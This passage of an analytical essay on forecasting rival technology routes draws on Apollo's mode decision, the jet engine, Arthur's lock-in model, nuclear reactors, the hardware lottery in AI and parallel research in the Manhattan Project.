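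Nobody can fully check these figures, because NASA built only one of the three routes. The estimates also changed. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, Holmes's staff calculated in June that lunar-orbit rendezvous would cost $9.2 billion, against $10.6 billion for the others, and would achieve a landing six to eight months sooner. By the autumn, NASA claimed a lead of ten months.

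The most disputed estimates were the chances of success. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Nicholas Golovin, who worked for Wiesner, found a NASA table in which lunar-orbit rendezvous was the most likely to end in disaster. Apollo Explorer recounts that Holmes's deputy Joseph Shea replied in early July that the table contained an error and that the three routes had essentially the same chances. Days later, Holmes told Congress that Earth-orbit rendezvous had half the chance of the other two. If the second launch were the only difference, that would mean half of all launches of the C-5, later named the Saturn V, failed. Of the 13 Saturn V rockets that NASA eventually launched, 12 reached their planned orbits, so Holmes's estimate for Earth-orbit rendezvous was probably too low.

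The dates are just as hard to check. When a congressman asked when the first landing would be, Holmes said only that it would come within the decade, because NASA had not yet worked out detailed schedules. The landing in July 1969 met that deadline, but it cannot show how much longer the other routes would have taken. George Low, a senior NASA manager, wrote in 1982 that Apollo would probably have failed by any other route, but NASA never tried another route to the Moon, so his judgement cannot be tested.

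Separability was still a large part of the argument. Wernher von Braun, whose Huntsville centre had favoured Earth-orbit rendezvous, explained the change to lunar-orbit rendezvous on 7 June 1962. In *Concluding Remarks by Dr. Werner von Braun about Mode Selection* (1962), he identified the two hardest design tasks as landing on the Moon and re-entering the Earth's atmosphere at high speed. Lunar-orbit rendezvous used a different vehicle for each task, so two teams could work in parallel and a change to one vehicle would seldom affect the other.

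Von Braun also favored the chosen plan because it kept existing contracts and factories in use, a reason unrelated to its design. Nova's first stage would have been about 50 feet across, too large for the New Orleans plant, whose roof was 40 feet high. A forecaster who considered only each plan's backing would have picked the same one.

Reeves, Scher and colleagues, in *The Apollo Lunar Orbit Rendezvous Architecture Decision Revisited*, later reran the comparison with modern tools and added a fourth option, a smaller direct flight on one C-5. One of their criteria measured how much the whole mission's weight grew when each element became 10% heavier, which is close to a measure of separability. Under the priorities of the 1960s, they made this criterion 43% of the score, and lunar-orbit rendezvous scored 0.80 against 0.56 for the small direct flight. Under modern priorities, they cut its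 share to 5% and gave more to reliability and running costs, and the small direct flight won by 0.89 to 0.74. They chose these percentages themselves, but their result suggests that separable parts mattered so much in 1962 because NASA had a deadline.

### Large projects and the cost of joining parts

Large, tightly linked technologies have often succeeded. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that larger plants account for almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970, and no small technology can yet replace a long-haul airliner. Columbia Business School (2012) describes how cargo ships grew from 2,000 tons to 150,000. Its researchers argued that many industries were close to the point where large numbers of small units would be cheaper, which implies that large units had been cheaper until then. The longitude race also fits this view poorly. Harrison's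 watch, a single mechanism whose parts all had to work together, was the first to meet the Act's limit, ahead of the lunar method, which divided neatly among astronomers, instrument makers and the people who calculated the almanac.

Dividing a project among teams creates the extra work of joining the parts. Suppose a project contains 60 months of work that teams can share equally, and each team after the first adds two months of joining at the end. One team would finish in 60 months, five teams in 20, and ten teams in 24. Each team after the sixth makes the project take longer.

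Von Braun worried in 1962 that every boundary between two rocket stages, two NASA centres or two contractors needed its own meetings and committees, and he wanted as few boundaries as possible. That concern helps explain why Earth-orbit rendezvous lost even though it too split the mission into pieces. It needed two launches to succeed within a short time, and if the second failed, the tanker was wasted. Lunar-orbit rendezvous also required a dangerous docking, but NASA practised for it in Earth orbit with a separate series of crewed flights, Project Gemini, in 1965 and 1966.

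Dividing a route into smaller parts also does little for a part that nobody yet knows how to build. Von Braun expected the direct flight on a single C-5 to become possible "once we know more about hyperbolic re-entry", meaning re-entry at the speed of a craft returning from deep space, and once better engines existed. The McNerney model leaves out this kind of knowledge. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes the whole family of such models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

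## The view that the need for new understanding decides

Engineers can be stuck on a part because they lack the time or money to build it, or because nobody yet knows how. Some forecasters think that missing knowledge decides most races, but they disagree about which route it favors. Some expect the route that needs the least new understanding to win, because managers can schedule engineering work but not discoveries. Others expect the winning route to come from new understanding, because engineers can use it to rule out designs that cannot work and to decide where to look for better ones.

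"Understanding" covers several kinds of knowledge. A skilled clockmaker could copy Harrison's H4 watch by measuring every part, without knowing why its balance withstands a ship's motion. A physicist might be able to explain this without knowing how to design a watch that keeps time, which also depends on which steel to use, how to oil the pivots and many other details.

### Why the route with less to discover might arrive first

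Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave a version of the first camp's argument. They thought people could probably copy a brain into software by extending existing technology, whereas artificial intelligence had no clear measure of how far away success was. Chapter 2 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) takes a similar view. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom thought the technologies needed to copy a brain looked attainable through incremental progress by very roughly the middle of the century. The reasoning applies to any goal that nature or an earlier inventor has already reached, since there is something to copy. It has four steps, and each is open to an objection.

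The argument starts from the claim that a copyist needs to know what the parts are and how each one responds, but not why the whole arrangement works. Sandberg and Bostrom call knowing why it works "functional understanding" and treat it as logically separate from knowing the details. The objection is that a copyist has to know which details matter, such as the tension of a watch's spring but not the colour of its dial. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this, writing that brain emulation needs some functional understanding, both to recognise the relevant data and to test the result.

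The next claim is that engineers can make up for missing understanding by copying the brain in finer detail. A model built from simple physical parts needs little theory but a great deal of computing, while a model built from large functional units needs more theory and less computing. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the computing might be fundamentally infeasible at the finest of their eleven levels of detail. According to the reading group, the physicist Richard Jones argues that the project is infeasible because a working copy of a brain would need simulation at the level of molecules.

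On this view, if copying needs no discoveries, forecasters can work out its date from trends in tools and costs. However, they can only schedule the prerequisites that somebody has listed. Sandberg and Bostrom assume, for example, that scientists can understand the smallest parts they copy well enough to simulate them accurately. If scientists can't do so yet, copying still needs a discovery that the schedule leaves out.

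The weakest step is the last, that a route waiting for a discovery will probably arrive later because nobody can schedule a discovery. A discovery with an unknown date may still come early. Suppose that one route will arrive in exactly 30 years, and that its rival needs a discovery with the same chance of happening every year and an average wait of 30 years. The rival then has a 63% chance of arriving first (1 − e⁻¹), and it remains more likely to arrive first unless its average wait is more than 43 years. The first camp's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that discoveries usually take much longer than scheduled work, and nobody can measure the average wait for a discovery that has never happened. Work on the scheduled route can also help the rival. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from brain emulation to be useful in artificial intelligence.

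### Why understanding might pick the winner

The second camp sees understanding as a way to avoid wasted attempts. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, engineers test changes at random and most of them fail. If a theory let engineers discard nine hopeless changes out of every ten without building them, each year's work would cover ten times as many changes. If the number of trials grows at a yearly rate of 0.30, as in the example in the previous section, this equals a head start of 7.7 years. But the head start doesn't grow, so a rival whose parts have fewer links would still improve faster and eventually catch up. To change the improvement rate itself, theory would have to do something more, such as show engineers how to separate the parts.

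Theory can also show that a successful technology is close to its limit. The historian Edward Constant called this situation a *presumptive anomaly* in a 1980 book on the jet engine. *An Evolutionary Perspective of Radical Innovation* (Carignani, 2018) quotes his definition, in which the existing technology has not failed, but science implies either that it will stop working well under future conditions or that a very different technology would do better.

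### The limits of the propeller

Constant's example was the propeller. Its tips move forward with the plane as they rotate, so they travel faster than the plane. *Innovation in civil jet aviation* (2006) explains that a propeller quickly loses efficiency once its tips exceed the speed of sound, and that its thrust also falls as the plane goes faster. At high altitude, sound travels at about 660 mph. If a plane flies at 300 mph there, its propeller tips can rotate at up to 588 mph before their combined speed reaches that of sound (by Pythagoras, 300² + 588² ≈ 660²). If it flies at 600 mph, they can rotate at only 275 mph.

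No plane of the 1920s came near 600 mph, but piston engines were improving quickly. Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* reports that the power of aircraft piston engines grew from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945, or about 12% a year. A forecaster who relied on trends would have had no reason to expect a change. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* describes an Italian racing plane that set a speed record of 440 mph in 1934 with two 12-cylinder engines and 2,800 horsepower, and reports that most people expected this kind of progress to continue. But the power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of speed. At 600 mph and the same altitude, that plane would have needed about 7,100 horsepower, even if its propellers had lost no efficiency.

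### Whittle's engine and von Ohain's

In 1928 Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet, wrote a thesis on the future of aircraft, and about a year later he thought of using a gas turbine to produce a jet. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes incoming air and fuel burns in it. The hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor, then leaves at the back as a jet that pushes the plane. Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930. Britain's Air Ministry turned the idea down because the practical difficulties of any gas turbine seemed too great.

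Whittle (1945) recalled in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* that the main objection was that available metals could not stand enough heat to leave much useful work after losses in the compressor and turbine. He disagreed because he expected a more efficient compressor than most engineers thought likely. Suppose that in a perfect engine the turbine would deliver two units of work for every unit the compressor needs. A turbine with 80% efficiency delivers 1.6 units. Most engineers doubted that Whittle's compressor would reach even 65% efficiency, at which it would need 1.54 units, leaving almost nothing. Whittle assumed 80%, at which it would need 1.25 units, leaving 0.35.

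High altitude helps too. The two-to-one ratio depends on the absolute temperature of the gas entering the turbine divided by that of the air leaving the compressor. If the intake air is at −56 °C instead of 15 °C, the ratio rises to about 2.65 and the surplus to 0.87. The plane's speed also compresses some of the air without work from the compressor, and the part of the gas's energy that goes into the jet avoids the turbine's losses. Because Whittle understood why gas turbines had failed, he could see that their failure was not inevitable and that a fast, high-flying jet was the best place to try them again.

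That understanding did not include how to build the engine. Whittle was fairly confident about the compressor and turbine but felt "rather out of my depth" on combustion, and in 1936 he searched an industrial fair for a burner company that would help. Most of the companies thought his requirements far too strict. The engine first ran on 12 April 1937 and several times sped up out of control, sending bystanders running, partly because fuel had collected unseen in the combustion chamber. Meher-Homji reports that in January 1939 alone the team tried ten fuel vaporisers and nine changes to the flame tube. The combustion problem eased only in the autumn of 1940, after three and a half years of mostly trial and error since the first run, when Isaac Lubbock of Shell developed a burner that sprayed the fuel as fine droplets.

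In Germany the physicist Hans von Ohain conceived a jet engine in 1935. Carignani, citing von Ohain's recollections, puts its first run about a month before that of Frank Whittle's engine, while Ian Whittle (2010), in *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, puts it in September 1937. Both dates are open to doubt, because von Ohain was recalling events of four decades earlier and Ian Whittle is Frank Whittle's son. The German engine flew first, in August 1939, and Frank Whittle's flew in May 1941. Both countries had jet fighters in service in 1944.

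If the two inventors worked independently, their reaching the same design from the same theory would be good evidence that theory led them there. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain*, Whittle knew nothing of von Ohain's work, and von Ohain knew of other patents but didn't draw on them. However, Ian Whittle's chronology records that German officials bought copies of Whittle's published patent in 1931 and sent them to research institutes and manufacturers.

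### Whether theory chose the turbojet

Theory gave engineers a reason to look beyond the propeller, but they could not determine from it which engine to build. Carignani describes many rival designs. Most industry experts preferred a gas turbine that drove a propeller or an enclosed fan. By the end of 1941 American companies were developing at least seven gas turbine engines, of which three were turbojets, three drove propellers and one drove a fan. The Italian engineer Secondo Campini's jet plane used a piston engine to compress the air, and it flew in 1940 with disappointing results.

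Theoretical expertise was also a poor guide to the winner. Alan Griffith, Britain's leading authority on gas turbines, had worked out how to treat turbine blades as small wings, but he judged Whittle's scheme impracticable. He later designed an engine for Rolls-Royce with fourteen stages that had to turn independently, which was too complex for the company to build successfully. Carignani credits the outsiders' success partly to "focused naïveté", meaning a useful ignorance of what specialists thought they knew. Maxime Guillaume, an agricultural engineer, had patented the basic layout of a turbojet in France in 1921, but no one could yet make a compressor or turbine good enough for the engine to work.

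Theory could also discourage people who applied it to the wrong goal. The share of a jet's energy that goes into pushing the plane is

2 / (1 + jet speed / plane speed)

where the jet speed is measured from the plane. For a jet of 1,200 mph, this share is 29% at 200 mph and 67% at 600 mph. Jets were therefore a bad choice for the slow planes of the early 1920s. A US government report by Edgar Buckingham on jet propulsion in 1922 was scientifically sound, according to Carignani, but historians blame it for putting Americans off jets, possibly because industry misunderstood it.

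The turbojet partly supports both views. Whittle used theory to identify the combination of a gas turbine and a jet at high speed. The gas turbine that came first had the parts closest to what already existed. Companies had improved compressors like Whittle's to boost piston engines at high altitude, and the steel for the first turbine came from steam turbines. Whittle still had to push every major part beyond previous experience, but Griffith's more ambitious engine would have needed its parts designed from scratch.

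This also limits what a forecaster can learn from a presumptive anomaly. Carignani notes that the concept describes a state, not a process, so it gives managers little guidance. It shows that an established route has a ceiling, but not when anyone will reach that ceiling or what will replace the route. Carignani's modern example is the approaching end of Moore's law. The chip industry had found no radically new successor by 2018.

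### Uncertain fields and confused ones

Even if theory rarely identifies the winner in advance, a forecaster might still learn something from how well researchers understand the problems in their field. Korzekwa found that experts nearly always disagreed, right up to a major advance, about which methods would work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser thought the winning design was viable. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the atomic bomb to fail completely. The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and this disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure. Disagreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that success is far off.

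Korzekwa distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from a lack of understanding. The researchers in these cases "mostly knew what they didn't know". Scientists argued for years about whether penicillin was stable, soluble and useful as a medicine, which helped delay the drug by ten years, but they agreed that the mould killed bacteria by producing a substance. A confused field doesn't agree on what the problem is. AI was closer to this in 1976, when Moravec thought it mainly lacked computing power and McCarthy thought it lacked ideas.

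On this view, important advances come from uncertain fields, not confused ones. The evidence is thin because Korzekwa looked at advances that happened, so the sample can't show how often uncertain fields fail, and it is easier to see in hindsight that a field was asking the right questions. Korzekwa also admits to not knowing how to distinguish uncertain fields from confused ones precisely. Flight may be an exception, because experts were still arguing in 1903 about how birds soar without flapping, although the Wright brothers had run their own experiments.

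### What a forecaster could check beforehand

A forecaster can look for a written list of unanswered questions. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, whom Sandberg and Bostrom quote, proposed that anyone designing a technology that does not exist yet should list the untested assumptions, along with experiments that would test them. Szabo called this a "falsifiable design" and thought no one should base an important decision on a proposal without one. Several experts could write such lists separately. The field is probably uncertain if their questions match, and probably confused if they differ.

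Whittle's project would have done well on this check. By 1936 it was clear which targets the engine had to meet:

| Part | Whittle's target | Best or expected at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure ratio of a single-stage compressor | about 4 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Compressor efficiency | 80% | 65% |
| Intensity of combustion | about 10 times that of boilers | that of boilers |

Whittle and the sceptics disagreed about whether anyone could meet these targets, but they agreed that the obstacles were the efficiency of the parts and the heat that the metals could stand. Whittle also correctly identified combustion as the bottleneck. The figures come from later accounts, but the search for a burner company in 1936 shows that he was already worried about it. Still, the list did not show how long the problem would take to solve.

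The other check is whether a small or crude version already works. It gives better evidence but less warning. Whittle had seen the case for a turbojet since 1929, but nobody had a working one until 1937, two years before the first flight and seven before jet fighters entered service. It also matters which problems a demonstration avoids. According to Ian Whittle's chronology, von Ohain's first engine ran on hydrogen, which burns much more readily than liquid fuel, and the engine first ran on liquid fuel around March 1938. The hydrogen test showed that the compressor and turbine could drive each other, but it showed little about combustion, the problem that took Whittle's team longest to solve.

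## The view that backing or chance decides and no one can tell in advance

Some people think that a forecaster cannot rank rival routes just by studying their features, such as improvement rates, separable parts and missing knowledge. A route may win because it got money, users or tools early, sometimes by luck, when a rival with the same help would have won instead. Or the routes may be so uncertain that nobody can rank them, in which case a sponsor who needs to reach the goal should pay for several. Economists developed both arguments, and the usual example of paying for several routes is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

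### How a small lead becomes permanent

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because makers learn from experience and users share parts, skills and standards. Economists call this *increasing returns to adoption*. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. In a model by the economist Brian Arthur, increasing returns make the winner depend on accidents. He circulated the model as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

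In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Everyone knows the payoffs, and each new user of a technology raises its payoff for later arrivals. An observer knows all of this but not the order in which people arrive, so to the observer the next arrival is equally likely to be an R or an S.

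These payoffs make a small example:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + number of A users | 7.5 + number of B users |
| S-type | 5.5 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

R-types choose A unless B has at least three more users, and S-types choose B unless A has at least five more. Between those limits everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one as if by coin toss. If B gets three users ahead, R-types start choosing B too, and from then on its lead can only grow. This is *lock-in*, a state in which a route stays ahead because it is already widely used, whatever its merits.

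A's lead is as likely to rise as to fall with each arrival, so its average over all possible races stays at zero. The race ends with A either five ahead or three behind. If *p* is the probability that A wins, then 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 3/8, or 37.5%. The race takes 15 arrivals on average, but one time in eight B wins after three because they are all S-types.

An observer who knows everyone's preferences can therefore do little better than guess. A forecast of 37.5% for A and 62.5% for B has an expected Brier score of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 50% each. The forecast improves only as the race goes on. Once A is three ahead, its chance of winning is 75%, and once it is five ahead, the result is certain.

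The worse technology can also win. Suppose that all buyers have the same preferences, that A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier user of A, and that B is worth 9 plus 2 for each earlier user of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer also chooses A. If everyone had chosen B, all buyers from the third onwards would have been better off. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 to the first buyer would have started everyone on B. After ten people have bought A, getting the next buyer to choose B would take a subsidy of more than 11. Arthur concluded that a government that wants to influence such a race has to act early.

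Lock-in depends on payoffs that keep rising with use. Arthur gave hydroelectric power as a case where payoffs eventually fall, because engineers use the best dam sites first. Such technologies settle into predictable market shares. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from wider use level off. Arthur left out owners who cut prices to win customers and buyers who wait to see what others do.

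It is also hard to prove that an inferior technology has won. Arthur's examples included the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol car, which beat steam cars that might have been as good with equal development. He cited a report that typists were 35% faster on the rival Dvorak keyboard. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the trials behind such claims were weak and that August Dvorak, the keyboard's designer, had been involved in some of them. The political scientist Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with the more modest result that economists can no longer assume markets choose the best technology.

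### The reactor that came from a submarine

Nuclear power is a better test, because the early leader got ahead for a reason that had little to do with electricity. A power reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away, and most types need a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so they split more atoms. Light water reactors use ordinary water for both. Canada developed reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, while Britain and France cooled theirs with gas and used graphite as the moderator.

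In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water reactors were inferior to other types but came to dominate because the US Navy had adopted them for submarines. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Its two main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or started eight power reactors in Europe and the United States. By the time other types were ready for the market, light water was entrenched.

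No one could have picked the winner from the cost studies of the time. A 1954 summary that Cowan cites put the cost of electricity per kilowatt-hour at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (thousandths of a dollar) for two light water designs, 6.5 for a fast breeder reactor, and 10.3, the highest, for a sodium-graphite reactor. Its author warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error. Yet a forecaster who ignored the designs and counted the Navy's orders would have chosen correctly. If backing decides a race, forecasters may be able to predict the result from the backing, even when nobody can judge the merits.

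Unlike Cowan, the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) concludes that the other reactor types lost in the United States because light water proved the most economical and reliable in government experiments and demonstration plants. Those results don't show whether light water won on merit or because of its backing, since the Navy had already paid to improve it. But one estimate in Cowan's notes puts the saving from experience at 12% after the first plant and a further 4% after the second. If that is right, a head start could have reversed the order of the three designs that cost between 6.4 and 6.8 mills, but could not have closed the gap with the one at 10.3.

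Heavy backing did not always work either. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In the 1960s the British government chose its own Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor over the American light water design, and Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* reports that critics have called this one of the worst decisions by any UK government. Cowan notes that the British reactors had become more reliable than other types by the mid-1980s, but by then the rest of the world was buying light water reactors. A forecaster would have had to compare the backing for each type across the whole market, not just check whether a type had government support.

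### The hardware lottery

Arthur's model fits the spread of a technology after its first success better than the race to achieve that success. People who adopt a technology are choosing between things that already work. A race often begins before any route works, and a route with no users gets no advantage from adoption. Harrison's watch succeeded without a market, and Whittle's engine ran before anyone had ordered one.

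Backing can still affect which route succeeds first through the tools that researchers happen to have. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term *hardware lottery* for a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections. Researchers had the central ideas by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications that the networks need. Graphics chips are fast at them because companies had designed the chips to draw images for video games. In 2012, one team trained a large network on thousands of ordinary processor cores, while another used two graphics chips to train AlexNet, the network that persuaded much of the field.

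An idea that lost the hardware lottery is hard to distinguish from one that was simply worse. Hooker gives capsule networks as a possible present-day loser, because some of their operations run badly on current chips. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that the lottery changed which ideas were cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, without proving the alternatives superior. The only real test is to run an idea on hardware that suits it, as happened when neural networks moved to graphics chips, and this is expensive.

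*The Grand Illusion* (Mince et al., 2023) measured some of the difficulty of moving popular machine-learning software to other types of hardware. The software could lose more than 40% of its key functions, and some of those that still worked became too slow to use.

Even so, the choice of chips has widened. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists graphics chips as the default for training the largest models, with Google's and Amazon's own chips as credible alternatives. For very quick answers, the default is now a chip that keeps the model in its own fast memory, such as Groq's or Cerebras's. The Cerebras chip covers 46,225 square millimetres and has about 900,000 cores, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026). But companies sell most of these chips to run the same kind of language model faster, so the chips do not provide the missing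 test of a very different approach to AI.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind discuss whether the hardware lottery matters in a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. If Sutton is right that the methods that make best use of computation win, neural networks became dominant because of their results, and improving one type of hardware speeds up everyone's work. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also allows that the lottery can accelerate progress by concentrating effort. But Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg worry that researchers won't notice what they have neglected until the dominant approach stalls. Under either position, a forecaster would make the same short-term bet, on the approach that fits the existing tools.

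### Forecasts that help cause their own success

Money and users go to the route that people expect to win, so a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose that 100 people must choose between two incompatible machines at the same time. Machine A is worth 10 to someone who uses it alone and machine B is worth 8, and each fellow user adds 1. If everyone believes a forecast that B will win, each person compares 107 from B with 10 from A and buys B. If everyone believes a forecast that A will win, they all buy A. Either forecast comes true if everyone believes it, so its success is no evidence that the forecaster knew anything about the machines. Arthur found in a 1989 article that rational expectations about other people's choices can strengthen lock-in in this way.

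The forecast that light water reactors would win helped to make them win. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant for a fixed price and promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear plants between 1962 and 1965. European countries took these orders as a sign that light water had succeeded, and their willingness to abandon gas-graphite designs then reassured the Americans. Buyers were relying on expectations rather than experience. In 1968 the average reactor on order had a capacity of 926 megawatts, while the largest that had run for a year or more had a capacity of 200. Cowan notes that the manufacturers' claims of lower costs "turned out to be far from true".

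Companies also use the theory deliberately. Eric Schmidt, a senior executive at Sun Microsystems in the 1990s, said "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Anyone scoring a route forecast should therefore ask whether the forecaster, or the people who believed the forecast, controlled enough funding or purchasing to make it come true.

### Paying for several routes

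A sponsor who can't rank the routes can still raise the chance that at least one works by funding several. If four independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one works is 76%.

That figure falls quickly if the routes can fail for the same reason. Suppose that all four depend on one condition, such as a law of physics nobody has tested or a material nobody can make yet. In every row of this table each route still has a 30% chance overall:

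| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it does | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 76% |
| 75% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

In the third row, even a hundred routes could not raise the chance above 50%. A sponsor gains more from one route that avoids the shared condition than from several that depend on it.

The economist Richard Nelson worked out when running routes side by side saves money in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). He argued that early estimates of cost and performance are unreliable, but that a sponsor can learn a great deal from the early stages of a project, which are cheap. The sponsor should therefore carry several designs as far as a prototype and drop all but the best before the expensive stage. Suppose a prototype costs $10 million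 and shows whether finishing that design will cost $100 million or $200 million, which are equally likely. Developing only one design costs $160 million on average, including its prototype. Testing two costs $145 million, testing three costs $142.5 million, and testing four costs about $146 million, because the fourth prototype adds more expense than it saves. If each prototype cost $40 million, developing only one design would be cheapest.

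Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) covers a sponsor who can try options one at a time. If every success is worth the same, his rule is to start with the option that has the lowest cost relative to its chance of success. Suppose one route has a 30% chance and costs $30 million, or $1 million per percentage point, while a long shot has a 10% chance and costs $5 million, or half a million per point. Trying the long shot first costs $32 million on average, against $33.5 million for the reverse order, because the sponsor can skip the second attempt if the first succeeds. The overall chance of success is 37% either way.

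Whether to run routes together or in turn depends mainly on the deadline. If the four 30% routes cost $1 million each, trying them in turn costs about $2.5 million on average, while running them together always costs $4 million. Both give a 76% chance of success, but trying them in turn can take four times as long.

Forecasters can underestimate the chance of reaching a goal by judging only one route to it. Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics pick one way a technology might work, find a difficult step, and conclude that the technology will fail. But a goal is out of reach only if every route fails, and a step blocks a route only if every way of completing it fails. Suppose a route has three independent prerequisites, and engineers have three independent ways to meet each one, each with a 50% chance of working. Each prerequisite then has an 87.5% chance of being met,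 and the route has about a 67% chance of success. With only one way to meet each prerequisite, the route would have a 12.5% chance.

Branwen used this to forecast which of two routes would first produce a human genome with many chosen traits. One route breeds successive generations of embryos in the laboratory. It depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, for which there is probably only one effective procedure. The other builds the genome chemically from scratch, which can be done by many methods. Branwen bet on the second, although the first had a considerable head start. The reasoning is sound if the many methods can fail independently. A forecaster can also count the methods available to a route before it has a record of improvement.

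Branwen's history is less reliable. He says both the Manhattan Project and Apollo pursued several methods in parallel until one worked, but NASA compared its three main routes to the Moon on paper and built only one.

### The Manhattan Project

The project did hedge. A bomb needed one of two materials. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, uranium-238, which is just over 1% heavier. Separating them meant using that small difference in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor, which the scientists called a pile, turns uranium-238 into it. The project considered five routes:

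| Route | How it worked | Judgement in late 1942 | What it had done by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spun uranium gas so that the heavier uranium-238 moved to the outside | The "weakest horse" | Small-scale tests only |
| Gaseous diffusion | Pumped uranium gas through a porous barrier, which uranium-235 crosses slightly faster | Promising, but nobody had a reliable barrier | Middle stage of enrichment |
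| Electromagnetic | Sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the lighter ones more | Ahead of gaseous diffusion in November, cut back in December | Last stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Separated the two kinds with a difference in temperature | Outside the main programme | First stage of enrichment |
| Pile | Made plutonium, which chemists then extracted | High priority, though some leaders had doubts | Plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |

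Smyth recalled in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official report of 1945, that the centrifuge had once seemed likely to be the best method. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, British scientists doubted in July 1941 that anyone could build machines that precise outside a laboratory, and they preferred gaseous diffusion. But in November a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called the centrifuge practical and further advanced than gaseous diffusion. The chemist Harold Urey estimated that a plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would need 40,000 to 50,000 centrifuges, and one making 100 grams would need 6,000.

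The electromagnetic method looked hopeless in 1940, when a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999). But the physicist Ernest Lawrence improved it so quickly that in March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt that it might offer a short cut to the bomb (*More Uranium Research*). Researchers also hedged within this route by working on three competing designs, though Lawrence's soon received by far the most effort (*Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*).

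Bush then asked the chemist James Conant to review every approach regardless of cost, according to the Nuclear Museum. On 23 May 1942 the review found no front-runner and recommended pushing the pile and the three main separation methods towards full production as fast as possible, according to the Department of Energy.

By the autumn, test centrifuges were achieving only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, so the small plant might need 25,000 of them instead of 6,000. Vibration shook the full-scale model, its seals leaked, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing. According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant told Bush in October that the centrifuge was the "weakest horse". He also doubted the plutonium project, whose backers he suspected of caring as much about nuclear power as about a bomb. Gaseous diffusion had not yet produced any uranium-235, according to Atomic Archive's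 *The Manhattan Project*, and there was serious doubt that a nickel barrier would be ready in quantity before the war ended.

On 12 November the project's leaders decided to take gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the pile straight to full-scale plants, skipping pilot plants. They ranked gaseous diffusion below the other two. Atomic Archive says they cancelled the centrifuge, but the Department of Energy's history records limited research on it until January 1944. By 16 December the ranking had changed. According to the history published by Y-12, the site of the electromagnetic plant, Bush's report of that date treated gaseous diffusion and the pile as viable and included a smaller electromagnetic plant only because Conant insisted. Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December.

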